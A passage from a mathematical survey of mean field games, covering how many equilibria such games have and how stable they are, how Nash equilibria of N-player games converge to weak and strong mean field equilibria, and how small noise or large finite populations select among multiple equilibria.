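In the target game with a smooth, bounded $h$, almost every starting mean gives an odd number of equilibria. Let $\psi(M)=(1+T)M-T\,h(M)$ be the starting mean that leads to the final mean $M$. By Sard's theorem, the values of $\psi$ at points where its slope is 0 form a set of measure zero. For any starting mean outside this set, the graph of $\psi$ crosses that level finitely many times, alternately upwards and downwards. The first and last crossings are upwards, so the number of crossings is odd. For $h(m)=2\tanh(2m)$ and $T=1$, the exceptional starting means are $\pm0.533$, where two of the three equilibria merge.

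The direction of the crossing also determines stability when $h$ is increasing. At an upward crossing, the best response $\varphi(m)=(m_0+Th(m))/(1+T)$ has a slope between 0 and 1, so repeated best responses that start nearby converge to the equilibrium. At a downward crossing the slope exceeds 1, so they move away from it. Stable equilibria always outnumber unstable ones by one. For $m_0=0$, the slope is 2 at the middle equilibrium and about $0.17$ at the outer ones. In the circle example, the slope of $f(B(\theta))$ is 0 at $\theta=0.2$, about $1.06$ at $0.3$ and about $0.98$ at $0.6$, so the middle equilibrium is again the unstable one.

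*Convergence to the Mean Field Game Limit* (2018) contains a similar result for a game in which players observe private signals and decide when to stop. The share $u$ of players who have stopped by time $t$ solves

$$u+F_t(r-cu)=1,$$

where $F_t$ is the distribution function of the signals and $r$ and $c$ are constants. Thus $u$ is the share of signals above $r-cu$, a threshold that falls as more players stop when $c$ is positive. At the smallest and largest solutions, the left-hand side can never cross the level 1 from above. The paper also argues that, for a generic choice of signals, the left-hand side crosses the level at the solutions instead of merely touching it. If it does not, an arbitrarily small shift of all the signals is enough to restore a condition of this kind.

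For games without noise, Bressan and Nguyen give examples of open sets of games with a unique equilibrium and other open sets of games with several. Small enough changes to a game in any of these sets therefore don't affect whether its equilibrium is unique. Neither uniqueness nor multiplicity is generic, since a generic property has to occur in every open set.

They also find open sets of games whose unique equilibrium is stable under best responses, and others whose unique equilibrium is unstable, as in their example in the plane. The target game has an unstable example in one dimension. Let $T=1$, $m_0=0$ and $h(m)=-4\tanh(m)$. Since $h$ is decreasing, the Lasry-Lions condition holds and the only equilibrium mean is 0. The best response to an expected mean $m$ is $-2\tanh(m)$, which has slope $-2$ at 0, so the equilibrium is unstable. Starting from an expected mean of $0.1$, repeated best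 responses give $-0.199$, $0.393$ and $-0.749$, and eventually alternate between about $1.915$ and $-1.915$.

A mean field game can have several equilibria even when its finite-player versions do not. Höfer and colleagues consider Markov perfect equilibria, in which closed-loop strategies are optimal from every state and time, for the finite-player versions of their discrete-time games. Exactly one such equilibrium exists when the time steps are small enough, on any horizon and without any monotonicity condition. Their uniqueness result for the mean field game also requires a short horizon.

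## What N-player equilibria converge to

Mean field games approximate games with many players in two senses. A mean field equilibrium gives the players of a large finite game strategies that they can hardly improve on, and Nash equilibria of the finite games approach mean field equilibria as the number of players grows. The first result has a short proof because every player's strategy is given. The second is harder to prove because strategies in the finite games can be complicated, and because the population's limiting behaviour can be random if there are several mean field equilibria.

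### Playing a mean field equilibrium in a finite game

Suppose a deterministic flow $m$ and a control $\alpha^*(t,x)$ form a mean field equilibrium, and each of $N$ players uses $\alpha^*$, looking only at their own state. The players have independent starting points and noises, and their speeds are at most $B$. The costs $F$ and $G$ change by at most $K\,W_1(m,m')$ when the distribution changes from $m$ to $m'$.

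The $N$ paths are then independent, and each player's state at time $t$ has distribution $m(t)$, so the empirical measure is a random sample of size $N$ from $m(t)$. On the line, $W_1$ is the area between two cumulative distribution functions. If $D(z)$ is the probability that a player is to the left of $z$, the share of the $N$ players to the left of $z$ has variance $D(z)(1-D(z))/N$, and hence

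$$\mathbb{E}\,W_1(\mu^N_t,m(t))\le\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\int\sqrt{D(z)(1-D(z))}\,dz.$$

The sampling error is of order $1/\sqrt N$. In $d\ge3$ dimensions, the expected $W_1$ distance shrinks more slowly, like $N^{-1/d}$. The rate is still $1/\sqrt N$ in every dimension if players react only to averages over the population, such as its mean.

If one player switches to another control $\beta$, the others' paths do not change, because their controls depend only on their own states. The deviator is never more than $2BT$ from where they would have been, so the empirical measure moves by at most $2BT/N$.

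Let $J(\beta,m)$ be the cost of $\beta$ against the fixed flow $m$, let $J^N(\beta)$ be the deviator's cost in the finite game, and let $\delta_N$ be the largest expected sampling error at any time. Since $\alpha^*$ is optimal against $m$,

$$J^N(\alpha^*)\le J(\alpha^*,m)+K(T+1)\delta_N\le J(\beta,m)+K(T+1)\delta_N\le J^N(\beta)+K(T+1)\Big(2\delta_N+\frac{2BT}{N}\Big).$$

The strategies therefore form an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, with $\varepsilon$ of order $1/\sqrt N$ when the state space is the real line. The bound also holds for a deviator who observes all the other players, because their positions carry no information about the deviator's own future noise, so observing them does not help against a fixed flow.

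If the population affects the players' drift, one player's deviation also changes how the others move. *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (2026) bounds this effect by a constant times the deviator's displacement divided by the number of players, so it also vanishes as the number of players grows.

The gain can be much smaller than the general bound. Take the target game with $h(m)=1+m/2$, $T=1$ and $s=1$, where everyone starts at 0 and aims for $4/3$. At time $t$, a player who watches the others can predict that the target will end up slightly away from $4/3$. The predicted gap has variance of about $t/(8(2-t)N)$, and using the prediction saves

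$$\frac12\int_0^1\frac{1}{(2-t)^2}\cdot\frac{t}{8(2-t)N}\,dt=\frac{1}{64N}.$$

With 100 players, this saving is about $0.00016$, compared with an equilibrium cost of $0.79$. The player can also pull the target closer by moving the mean, but this saves only an amount of order $1/N^2$. Both savings are small because the cost is smooth and $\alpha^*$ is already optimal against the limiting flow, so a small error in the expected target has only a second-order effect on the cost.

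The argument does not require a unique equilibrium. Lacker (2018), in *On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria*, proves that every strong equilibrium (one with a deterministic flow) is a limit of $\varepsilon$-equilibria in this way. He assumes individual noise, a compact set of actions and bounded, continuous costs, but allows the control $\alpha^*$ to be discontinuous.

### Limits of one-shot games

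Convergence is easiest to settle when players choose only once. Limits of Nash equilibria are then mean field equilibria, as in the first section. This also holds if players randomise independently, because the law of large numbers keeps the empirical measure of their choices close to the average of the distributions they use.

For example, if a share $p$ of the drivers who meet on a narrow road swerves right, swerving right costs $5(1-p)$ on average and swerving left costs $1+4p$. The finite game has equilibria in which all drivers swerve right, all swerve left, or each swerves right with probability $4/9$. As the number of drivers grows, the share swerving right in these three equilibria tends to 1, 0 and $4/9$, and all three limits are mean field equilibria.

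The limit can be random if all players see the same signal before choosing, such as a public coin toss that tells everyone which side to take. Given the signal, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, so the argument above applies and the limit is a mixture of mean field equilibria, meaning a random choice among them. In games that take place over time, a signal can arrive after the players have made some of their choices.

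### Substituting the solution of the master equation

If the master equation has a smooth solution $U$, the mean field equilibrium is unique, and Cardaliaguet and colleagues use $U$ to construct an approximate solution of the finite game. Let $\mu^{N,i}$ be the empirical measure of all players except $i$, and define

$$u^i(t,x_1,\dots,x_N)=U(t,x_i,\mu^{N,i}).$$

Player $j$ carries weight $1/(N-1)$ in this measure, so for $j\ne i$,

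$$D_{x_j}u^i=\frac{1}{N-1}D_mU(t,x_i,\mu^{N,i},x_j),\qquad \Delta_{x_j}u^i=\frac{1}{N-1}\mathrm{div}_y[D_mU](t,x_i,\mu^{N,i},x_j)+O\Big(\frac1{N^2}\Big).$$

We now insert $u^i$ into the Nash system, the $N$ coupled equations for the players' values $v^i$. The sum of the Laplacians over $j$ becomes the integral with the divergence in the master equation, up to an error of order $1/N$. The sum that accounts for the other players' steering becomes the master equation's last integral. The error here is also of order $1/N$, because player $j$ reacts to $\mu^{N,j}$ rather than $\mu^{N,i}$, and these two measures differ only in the position of one player. The functions $u^i$ therefore solve the Nash system up to a remainder of order $1/N$.

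It remains to show that a small remainder means a small difference between $u^i$ and $v^i$. Let $e(t)$ be the expected value of $(u^i-v^i)^2$ at time $t$, evaluated along the equilibrium paths and averaged over the players. Itô's formula gives

$$e(t)+\frac{s^2}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb{E}\int_t^T|D_{x_i}(u^i-v^i)|^2dr\le C\int_t^Te(r)\,dr+\frac{C}{N^2}.$$

The individual noise produces the gradient term on the left, which is large enough to absorb the errors in the players' steering. By Gronwall's inequality, $e$ is of order $1/N^2$, so the finite-player values differ from those of the mean field game by order $1/N$ on average. The equilibrium paths are also within order $1/N$, on average, of the paths of players who steer by $-D_pH(x_i,D_xU(t,x_i,\mu^{N,i}))$. The empirical distribution of those players differs from the limiting flow mostly by sampling error, which is larger than order $1/N$.

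This covers every closed-loop equilibrium, because a sufficiently regular solution of the Nash system gives the unique one (*Quantitative convergence for displacement monotone Mean Field Games of control*, 2025). *Closed-loop convergence for mean field games with common noise* (Lacker and Le Flem, 2021) describes later uses of the substitution, including a central limit theorem for the empirical measure and estimates of the probability of large deviations from the limit.

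Because the method requires a smooth $U$, it cannot handle games with several mean field equilibria. A short horizon can replace monotonicity. In discrete time, for example, Höfer and colleagues use the master equation to prove that finite-player equilibria converge if the horizon and the time steps are short enough.

### Random limits

In *A general characterization of the mean field limit for stochastic differential games*, Lacker (2014) dropped the uniqueness assumption for open-loop controls. He found that the limiting flow of a population without common noise can be random without being a mixture of equilibria with deterministic flows.

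To describe such limits, he uses weak equilibria. In the version for games without common noise, a weak equilibrium consists of a random flow $\mu$, a control $\alpha^*(t,x,\mu)$ that uses only the part of the flow up to time $t$, and the resulting path $X$ of a player, such that

- the flow is independent of the player's starting point and noise,
- $\alpha^*$ has the lowest expected cost among all controls of this form, and
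- at every time $t$, $\mu(t)$ is the distribution of $X_t$ conditional on the flow up to time $t$.

If the flow $\mu$ is deterministic, this is the usual definition of a mean field equilibrium, which Lacker calls strong. If $\mu$ is random, it acts like a common noise that the players create themselves. They see the flow as it unfolds but don't know its future.

His example is the earlier game with free velocities between $-1$ and $1$ and terminal cost $-M\,X_T$, where $M$ is the final mean. If $T=2$ and everyone starts at 0, the final mean in a strong equilibrium is $2$, $0$ or $-2$.

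Now suppose everyone stands still until time 1, when a fair coin toss sends them all right or left at full speed. The final mean is $1$ or $-1$. After the toss, moving with the others is optimal. Before it, the expected final mean is 0, so every control is equally good, including standing still. This is a weak equilibrium, but neither value of its final mean occurs in a strong equilibrium. Its expected cost is $-1$, compared with $-4$ in the two outer strong equilibria and 0 in the middle one.

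If a player knew from the start that the final mean would be 1, they would move to the right from time 0. In the weak equilibrium they can't, because the coin has not been tossed yet. The best control against a random flow is therefore not the best control against each of its possible realisations.

The target game has weak equilibria of the same kind. Take $h(m)=2\tanh(2m)$, $T=1$ and $m_0=0$, for which the strong equilibria have final means $0$ and $\pm0.9575$. Suppose the players learn from a fair coin toss at time $1/2$ whether the target is $1.551$ or $-1.551$. Until then they steer towards the average of the two targets, 0, so the population's mean stays at 0. In the remaining time they cover a third of the distance to the target on average, so the final mean is $\pm0.517$. Since $2\tanh(2\cdot0.517)=1.551$, the target is consistent with the final mean. Excluding the noise term, which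 is the same in all the equilibria, a player starting at 0 has an expected cost of about $0.80$, compared with $0.92$ in the outer strong equilibria and 0 in the middle one.

The coin toss could take place at any time up to $2/3$. After that, at most $1/3$ of a unit of time is left, and the remaining game has only one equilibrium. The target game therefore has infinitely many weak equilibria but only three strong ones.

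Lacker also gives a condition under which every weak equilibrium is a mixture of strong ones. Suppose a single rule, using only the past of the flow, gives an optimal control for every deterministic flow. The same rule is then available and optimal when the flow is random. If optimal controls are also unique, players must follow this rule in every weak equilibrium, so each realisation of the flow is a strong equilibrium. The condition holds if players have no control, but it is hard to satisfy otherwise, because the best control usually depends on the future of the flow.

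### Limits of open-loop equilibria

For open-loop controls, Lacker shows that any sequence of $\varepsilon_N$-equilibria with $\varepsilon_N\to0$ has a subsequence along which the distributions of the empirical measures converge, and that every such limit is a weak equilibrium. Conversely, every weak equilibrium is the limit of some such sequence. The players' average cost converges too.

The players may use different strategies, and each player's strategy may depend on the noises of all the others. Most earlier convergence theorems let each player's strategy depend only on that player's own state or noise, which makes the players' paths nearly independent and the limit deterministic. Lasry and Lions conjectured that convergence does not require this restriction. *On the connection between symmetric N-player games and mean field games* also allows full information, but it identifies the limit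 as a mean field equilibrium only when the limiting flow is deterministic.

Lacker's theorem covers games with common noise and games with no noise. Like his existence theorem, it does not cover the target game. It also does not specify which strategies to use to reach a given weak equilibrium. The strategies in the proof may differ between players, and each may depend on every player's noise.

### Limits of closed-loop equilibria

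Under closed-loop controls, a deviation by one player can change the behaviour of all the others. Lacker proves that limits of $\varepsilon_N$-equilibria are still weak equilibria in this setting, where controls may depend on the whole history of all the players' states. The result assumes individual noise, a compact and convex set of actions, bounded and continuous drift and costs, and a convexity condition that allows one action to replace a mixture of actions.

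The proof has three parts, which are easiest to describe for the model $dX^i=\alpha^i\,dt+s\,dW^i$ with speeds of at most $B$.

As in the existence proof, the speed bound limits how fast any path can oscillate, so by compactness the random flows $\mu^N$ have a subsequence that converges in distribution to some random flow $\mu$.

**The limiting control.** Lacker records each player's path and relaxed control, and takes the limit of the empirical measure of these pairs. He then averages the velocities of all players at $x$ at time $t$, given the flow up to time $t$, to get a control $\alpha^*(t,x,\mu)$ that reproduces the flow $\mu$. The convexity condition ensures that the averaging does not raise the expected cost.

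To show that $\alpha^*$ is optimal, we compare it with another control $\beta$ by giving $\beta$ to one player $k$ and leaving everyone else's strategy unchanged. In an $\varepsilon_N$-equilibrium, this lowers the player's cost by at most $\varepsilon_N$. If the flow $\mu^{N,(k)}$ that results from the deviation is close to $\mu^N$, then averaging this inequality over all $k$ and letting $N\to\infty$ should show that the cost of $\alpha^*$ is no higher than that of $\beta$. The two flows may not be close, however. For example, if everyone's control depends on player 1's position, then player 1 can move the whole population.

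Lacker shows that few players can have so much influence. By Girsanov's theorem, the paths after player $k$ deviates have the same distribution as the original paths reweighted by a random factor $\zeta^k$ with mean 1, where

$$d\zeta^k_t=\zeta^k_t\,\theta^k_t\cdot dW^k_t,\qquad |\theta^k_t|\le\frac{2B}{s}.$$

The vector $\theta^k_t$ is the difference between the new and the old velocity, divided by $s$. Because the noises $W^k$ are independent, the variables $\zeta^k_T-1$ are uncorrelated, even if the controls depend on all the states. Each has variance at most $C^2=e^{4B^2T/s^2}-1$, so their average has variance at most $C^2/N$. For any set $A$ of flows,

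$$\left|\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N\mathbb{P}\big(\mu^{N,(k)}\in A\big)-\mathbb{P}\big(\mu^N\in A\big)\right|=\left|\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N\zeta^k_T-1\Big)\mathbf 1_{\{\mu^N\in A\}}\Big]\right|\le\frac{C}{\sqrt N}.$$

A deviation by a randomly chosen player therefore has almost no effect on the distribution of the flow. Lacker also needs the joint distribution of the deviator's path and the flow to find the deviator's cost. He obtains it by treating the pairs $(X^k,\zeta^k)$ as particles in one more dimension.

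The same estimate limits the number of influential players. If $n$ players could each raise the probability of the same event by $\delta$, averaging over these players alone would give $\delta\le C/\sqrt n$, so there are at most $C^2/\delta^2$ of them, however large the population is. For $B=T=s=1$, at most 214 players can each raise the probability of a given event by one half.

The estimate depends on the individual noise, since $C$ tends to infinity as $s$ tends to 0. If players could observe one another's controls, they would notice a deviation immediately and could punish it by changing their own behaviour. As Lacker and Le Flem point out, such threats can sustain many equilibria that have no counterpart in the mean field game, as in the folk theorem for repeated games. Individual noise makes small changes in a player's control hard for the others to distinguish from random fluctuations.

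If the costs satisfy the Lasry-Lions condition, and suitable linearity and convexity conditions hold, there is only one weak equilibrium and it is strong. Every sequence of closed-loop $\varepsilon_N$-equilibria then converges to it. This result requires much less smoothness than the argument through the master equation, but it gives no rate of convergence.

### Which weak equilibria large games reach

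For closed-loop controls, Lacker's results leave a gap, which Iseri and Zhang (2022), in *Set Values for Mean Field Games*, summarise as

$$\{\text{strong equilibria}\}\subset\{\text{limits of }N\text{-player }\varepsilon_N\text{-equilibria}\}\subset\{\text{weak equilibria}\}.$$

The set of limits of N-player equilibria can be larger than the set of strong equilibria. Lacker gives examples in which the players' own noise determines which of two strong equilibria occurs, so the limit is a mixture of the two.

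Going from a weak equilibrium to a finite game is difficult because the control $\alpha^*(t,x,\mu)$ doesn't determine the flow. If it did, the flow would not be random. In the game with the coin toss, the rule "from time 1, move in the direction the population is moving" is consistent with everyone going right and with everyone going left. If $N$ players adopt such a rule, we generally can't know which flow will emerge, or with what probabilities.

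Lacker's examples are all mixtures of strong equilibria, and he left open whether closed-loop play can lead to any other weak equilibrium. In the coin-toss game it can, if controls may depend on past positions. Let all players use zero control until time 1 and then move at full speed in the direction their mean moved during $[1-1/N,1]$. By symmetry, they go right or left with probability one half each. Nobody can predict the direction before this interval begins, so there is no reason to move early, and the interval is too short to matter. One player's own movement accounts for a share of order $1/\sqrt N$ of the random change in the mean, so it hardly affects the sign. The possible gain from deviating vanishes as $N$ grows, and the final mean converges to $\pm1$.

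In this example, the sampling noise of the population replaces the coin. Lacker and Le Flem instead let the players' controls depend on a common signal, a random process that everyone sees and that is independent of the individual noises and starting points. If the signal is the flow $\mu$ of the weak equilibrium, each player can use $\alpha^*(t,X^i_t,\mu)$. All players then follow the same realisation of $\mu$, and the empirical measure converges to it. With bounded and sufficiently regular data, every weak equilibrium is therefore a limit of $\varepsilon_N$-equilibria.

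Lacker and Le Flem prove that limits of equilibria with signals are still weak equilibria, and extend the convergence theorem to games with common noise and unbounded drifts and costs. With common noise $W^0$, the control may also depend on the history of $W^0$, and $\mu(t)$ is the distribution of $X_t$ conditional on $\mu$ and $W^0$ up to time $t$. An equilibrium is strong if $\mu$ is a function of $W^0$ alone.

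Djete (2021), in *Large population games with interactions through controls and common noise*, removed the need for an extra signal. He proves that every weak equilibrium is a limit of ordinary closed-loop $\varepsilon_N$-equilibria, so that the last inclusion becomes an equality. The theorem requires

- a common noise that acts in every direction (its matrix is invertible),
- individual noise that is nowhere degenerate,
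- a compact set of actions, with bounded costs and a bounded, Lipschitz drift, and
- controls that may depend on the whole history of the players' states.

The common noise moves the entire population, so the players can reconstruct it almost exactly from the empirical measure and use it in place of a separate source of randomness. Djete first approximates the weak equilibrium by flows that depend only on the common noise and are optimal up to a small error, then gives the corresponding controls to the finite population. He also covers games in which players interact through their controls, and shows that open-loop and closed-loop $\varepsilon_N$-equilibria have the same limits.

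Lacker and Le Flem describe the question as open for controls that depend only on the players' current states, even without common noise. *Non-exchangeable mean field games with moderate interactions and common noise* (2026) still calls it delicate to construct closed-loop approximate equilibria from an arbitrary relaxed equilibrium. It proves that N-player equilibria converge when players differ in how strongly they affect one another, and it constructs approximate N-player equilibria from mean field equilibria in which each player uses a single action at a time.

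All these converse results concern $\varepsilon_N$-equilibria. Exact Nash equilibria can have fewer limits, and Cecchin and Dianetti note that a mean field equilibrium need not be one of them. Convergence of the set of equilibrium values is a separate question from convergence of the flows, and it depends on which controls the players may use.

### Private signals and unknown dynamics

In Aumann's correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a strategy for every player at random and tells each player only their own, and nobody gains by disobeying. Campi and Fischer (2020), in *Correlated equilibria and mean field games*, define the mean field version for games with finitely many states in discrete time. The mediator draws a random flow and gives each player a strategy, and the strategies together reproduce the flow. Suppose the mediator tells either one fifth or four fifths of the drivers on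 the narrow road to swerve right, with equal probability. A driver who hears "right" infers that the larger share is four times as likely as the smaller, and expects a cost of $1.6$ from obeying and $3.72$ from swerving left. A driver who hears "left" expects $2.28$ from obeying and $3.4$ from swerving right. Everybody obeys, although neither share is a mean field equilibrium. This can happen even in a one-shot game because the players' information is private. Campi and Fischer prove that symmetric correlated equilibria of the finite games converge to such solutions when players commit to strategies that depend only on time and their own state, and that each solution gives approximate correlated equilibria of the finite games. *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022) shows that their definition agrees with one based directly on the mediator's random draw.

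The flow can also be random because the players do not know how their states evolve. *Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies games in discrete time with finitely many states, where players know only a set of possible transition probabilities and maximise their worst-case payoff. Even if everyone's strategy is fixed, the population's next distribution depends on which transition probabilities apply, so nobody can compute the flow in advance. Players therefore need strategies that depend on the current distribution as well as their own state. With such strategies, every mean field equilibrium with continuous strategies is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the $N$-player game if $N$ is large enough, and limits of finite-player equilibria are mean field equilibria.

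## Which equilibria large finite games and small noise select

Every mean field equilibrium with a deterministic flow gives an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of a large finite game, but the exact equilibria of finite games may approach only some of them. The middle equilibrium of the target game shows how this can happen. Take $h(m)=2\tanh(2m)$, $T=1$ and $s=1$, let everyone start at 0, and suppose that all $N$ players steer towards 0. By chance, their mean drifts away from 0 by an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$. A player who watches the others and adjusts can save only about $1/N$. (The saving calculated in the previous section grows with the square of the slope of $h$, which is now 4 instead of $1/2$.)

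In an exact equilibrium, players exploit even savings this small. Each player moves towards the side to which the mean has drifted and expects the others to do the same. Near 0, a shift in the expected final mean shifts the best response by twice as much, so the drift grows until the population is close to one of the outer equilibria.

### A game with two states

*On the Convergence Problem in Mean Field Games* (Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues, 2018) proves a result of this kind for players with two possible states, $-1$ and $1$. Each player chooses the rate $a$ at which they switch to the other state, and minimizes the expected value of $\int_0^T \frac{a^2}{2}\,dt - Mx$. Here $x$ is the player's state at time $T$, and $M$ is the share of players in state $1$ at that time minus the share in state $-1$. Players therefore want to end up in the majority state.

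If players expect $M>0$, those in state 1 stay there and the others switch at rate $2M/(1+M(T-t))$. Starting from an initial difference $m_0$ between the shares, this expectation is correct if

$$(1-M)(1+MT)^2=1-m_0,$$

and a mirror-image equation holds for $M<0$. If $m_0=0$, there is one equilibrium for $T\le1/2$ and there are three for longer horizons. For $T>2$, there are three from almost every start. With $T=1$ and 55% of the players starting in state 1, the share that finishes there can be 84%, 44% or 23%.

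When players observe everyone's state, the finite game has exactly one equilibrium. In this equilibrium, a player in the same state as most others never switches, so a majority can only grow. As $N$ increases, play therefore converges to the mean field equilibrium in which the initial majority keeps its lead (the 84% equilibrium in the example).

The proof substitutes a solution of the master equation into the equations of the finite game, as in the previous section. No smooth solution exists here. The equation reduces to one for $Z(\tau,m)$, the advantage of being in state 1 when $\tau$ units of time remain and the shares differ by $m$:

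$$\partial_\tau Z+\partial_m\Big(\frac{m\,Z|Z|}{2}-\frac{Z^2}{2}\Big)=0,\qquad Z(0,m)=2m.$$

This is a conservation law, like those that describe shock waves in a gas. Its solutions can develop jumps, and many such solutions may satisfy the equation in integrated form. The entropy solution is the one obtained by adding a small diffusion term to the equation and letting that term shrink to zero. Here it jumps only at $m=0$, when more than $1/2$ unit of time remains, and is smooth on either side. Since the majority never changes, the finite population stays on the side where it started, where the solution is smooth, so the substitution works. The players' values converge at rate $1/N$ and their paths at rate $1/\sqrt N$, with constants that become infinite as the starting shares approach one half.

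The argument does not cover a population that starts exactly evenly split. In simulations of this case, Cecchin and colleagues find that the population follows each of the two outer equilibria with probability one half.

### Withdrawing money from a bank

A finite game can also have many equilibria. In *Convergence to the Mean Field Game Limit*, Nutz, San Martin and Tan study depositors who earn interest at rate $r$ until they withdraw, but lose everything if the bank fails first. A depositor estimates the failure rate as a private signal plus $c$ times the share of others who have withdrawn, and withdraws when the estimate reaches $r$. *A Mean Field Game of Optimal Stopping* (2016) gives the simplest example of multiple equilibria. If everyone's signal is $r-c$, nobody withdrawing is an equilibrium, and so is everybody withdrawing at once.

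When depositors' signals vary, the equilibrium share $u$ of withdrawals solves the equation given earlier, $u+F_t(r-cu)=1$. Let $\lambda$ be $c$ times the density of signals at the threshold $r-cu$. When one of $n$ depositors withdraws, the threshold falls by $c/n$, so on average $\lambda$ others want to follow. A chance withdrawal therefore causes a limited number of others if $\lambda<1$ and starts a run if $\lambda>1$.

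The paper shows that equilibria with $\lambda<1$ are limits of $n$-player equilibria, while those with $\lambda$ sufficiently far above 1 are not. Equilibria with $\lambda=1$ may or may not be such limits, and the $n$-player equilibria may converge to a random mixture.

Counting the $n$-player equilibria near a solution explains the difference. For exactly $k$ depositors to have withdrawn, two things must be true:

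- exactly $k$ signals are at or above $r-c(k-1)/n$, because each depositor who has withdrawn sees $k-1$ others who have done so, and
- no signal lies between $r-ck/n$ and $r-c(k-1)/n$, because that depositor would also withdraw.

The interval in the second condition contains $\lambda$ signals on average, so for large $n$ it is empty with probability about $e^{-\lambda}$. Summing the probabilities over all $k$ near the solution gives an expected number of equilibria of about $e^{-\lambda}/|1-\lambda|$. This is $1.2$ for $\lambda=1/2$ and $0.135$ for $\lambda=2$, so when $\lambda=2$ the chance that the finite game has any equilibrium near the solution is at most 14%. Such a solution can appear in the limit only as part of a mixture, with limited weight.

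### Adding common noise

Common noise can make a game's equilibrium unique. Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom use this to select among the equilibria of a game without common noise. They add a little common noise, find the only equilibrium and then let the noise vanish. The method is easiest to follow in the target game.

Suppose that $dX=\alpha\,dt+s\,dW+\varepsilon\,dB$, where the Brownian motion $B$ is the same for all players and $\varepsilon$ is its strength. The final mean $M$ is now random, and players steer towards the target they currently expect. The average control is the expected value of $h(M)-M$ given the common noise so far. Let $b(\tau,a)$ be this average control, which is the velocity of the population's mean apart from the noise, when the mean is $a$ and $\tau$ units of time remain. Since an expected value of this kind does not change on average as information arrives, Itô's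 formula gives

$$\partial_\tau b=b\,\partial_ab+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\partial_{aa}b,\qquad b(0,a)=h(a)-a.$$

This is Burgers' equation up to a change of sign. Without the last term, $b$ is constant along the lines that the mean follows in equilibrium, and these lines can cross. The last term is a diffusion term, which keeps $b$ smooth. The mean then obeys $dm_t=b(T-t,m_t)\,dt+\varepsilon\,dB_t$, which has exactly one solution, and this solution determines the equilibrium.

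A change of variables due to Cole and Hopf solves the equation explicitly:

$$b(\tau,a)=\frac{\int\frac{y-a}{\tau}\,e^{-P(y)/\varepsilon^2}\,dy}{\int e^{-P(y)/\varepsilon^2}\,dy},\qquad P(y)=\frac{(y-a)^2}{2\tau}+\frac{y^2}{2}-\ln\cosh(2y).$$

The velocity $b$ is a weighted average of the velocities that would bring the mean to each possible final position $y$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, almost all the weight falls on the positions where $P$ is smallest. For $a=0$ and $\tau=1$, $P(y)=y^2-\ln\cosh(2y)$, which is lowest at the two outer equilibria, $\pm0.9575$. These two positions have equal weight by symmetry, so $b=0$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a mean $0.01$ to the right of 0, the right-hand position has almost seven times the weight of the left-hand one, and the mean moves right at a speed of about $0.7$.

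In the limit, $b$ is the entropy solution, which jumps at $a=0$. The mean moves right if it is positive and left if it is negative. Without noise, a population that starts at 0 could stay there for a while, because the limiting equation does not determine the direction at 0. With noise, the mean leaves a zone of width about $\varepsilon^2$ within a time of about $\varepsilon^2$, and it is equally likely to go either way. As $\varepsilon$ tends to 0, the population follows one of the two outer equilibria from the start, each with probability one half. The limit is a weak equilibrium because this choice remains random.

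Stochastic equations with vanishing noise show the same behaviour in general. This is known as the Peano phenomenon, and Lacker uses it in the examples of mixtures mentioned earlier.

### The lowest-cost rule

Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom compare three ways of choosing an equilibrium. In their game, each player wants to finish near the population's final mean divided by a constant, capped at $\pm1$. Players start at 0, and there are three equilibria, with targets $-1$, $0$ and $1$. The three rules are to

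- take the equilibrium with the lowest cost for a player,
- add common noise and let it vanish, and
- take the limit of the open-loop equilibria of the $N$-player games.

The lowest-cost rule picks the target 0. The other two methods both give the targets $-1$ and $1$ with probability one half each. They agree because the players' individual noises together move the mean randomly with strength $s/\sqrt N$, which acts as a common noise that vanishes as $N$ grows. If the population starts away from 0, both methods should give the equilibrium that stays on the same side.

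Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom also argue that the lowest-cost rule has little to recommend it. Adding any function of the final mean to every player's cost leaves the mean field equilibria unchanged, because no player can influence that function, but it can change which equilibrium is cheapest. In the target game, the terminal cost is

$$\frac{(X_T-h(M))^2}{2}=\frac{X_T^2}{2}-X_T\,h(M)+\frac{h(M)^2}{2}.$$

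Without the last term, the equilibria are the same but their ranking is reversed. Excluding the noise term, the cost to a player at 0 is still 0 in the middle equilibrium but falls from $0.917$ to $-0.917$ in the outer ones.

### The control problem behind the average player

Cecchin and Dianetti show why large finite games select the outer equilibria. For a class of linear-quadratic games that includes the target game, they find an optimisation problem whose solution is the average position of the $N$ players in equilibrium.

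Let $M$ be the average final position of all $N$ players. Player $i$'s own position counts in $M$ with weight $1/N$, so the player's optimal control satisfies

$$\alpha^i_t=-\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\Big(1-\frac{h'(M)}{N}\Big)\big(X^i_T-h(M)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the expected value given the information at time $t$. Averaging over the players gives an equation for the average control $\beta$ that involves only the mean:

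$$\beta_t=-\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\Big(1-\frac{h'(M)}{N}\Big)\big(M-h(M)\big)\Big].$$

A single controller who moves the mean by $dm_t=\beta_t\,dt+\frac{s}{\sqrt N}\,d\overline W_t$, where $\overline W$ is a Brownian motion, would satisfy the same equation when minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^T\frac{\beta_t^2}{2}\,dt+\frac{m_T^2}{2}-\ln\cosh(2m_T)+\frac{R(m_T)}{N}\right].$$

The remainder $R$ satisfies $R'(m)=-h'(m)(m-h(m))$. Because of the noise, this equation and the motion of the mean together have only one solution, so the mean of the Nash equilibrium must be the controller's optimal path.

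The controller's cost includes the term $-\ln\cosh(2m)$ because its derivative is $-h(m)$, the part of a player's terminal incentive that depends on the population. This makes the mean field game a potential game, although the finite game is not one. The controller's cost therefore differs from the players' total cost.

**The limit.** Let $J_N(\beta)$ be the controller's cost, $J(\beta)$ the same cost without the noise and the remainder, and $\beta^N$ the optimal control with $N$ players. Cecchin and Dianetti bound the controls $\beta^N$ and the paths of the mean uniformly in $N$, so a subsequence converges in distribution to some possibly random control $\beta^\infty$. For any deterministic control $\beta$,

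$$\mathbb{E}\,J(\beta^\infty)\le\liminf_N J_N(\beta^N)\le\lim_NJ_N(\beta)=J(\beta).$$

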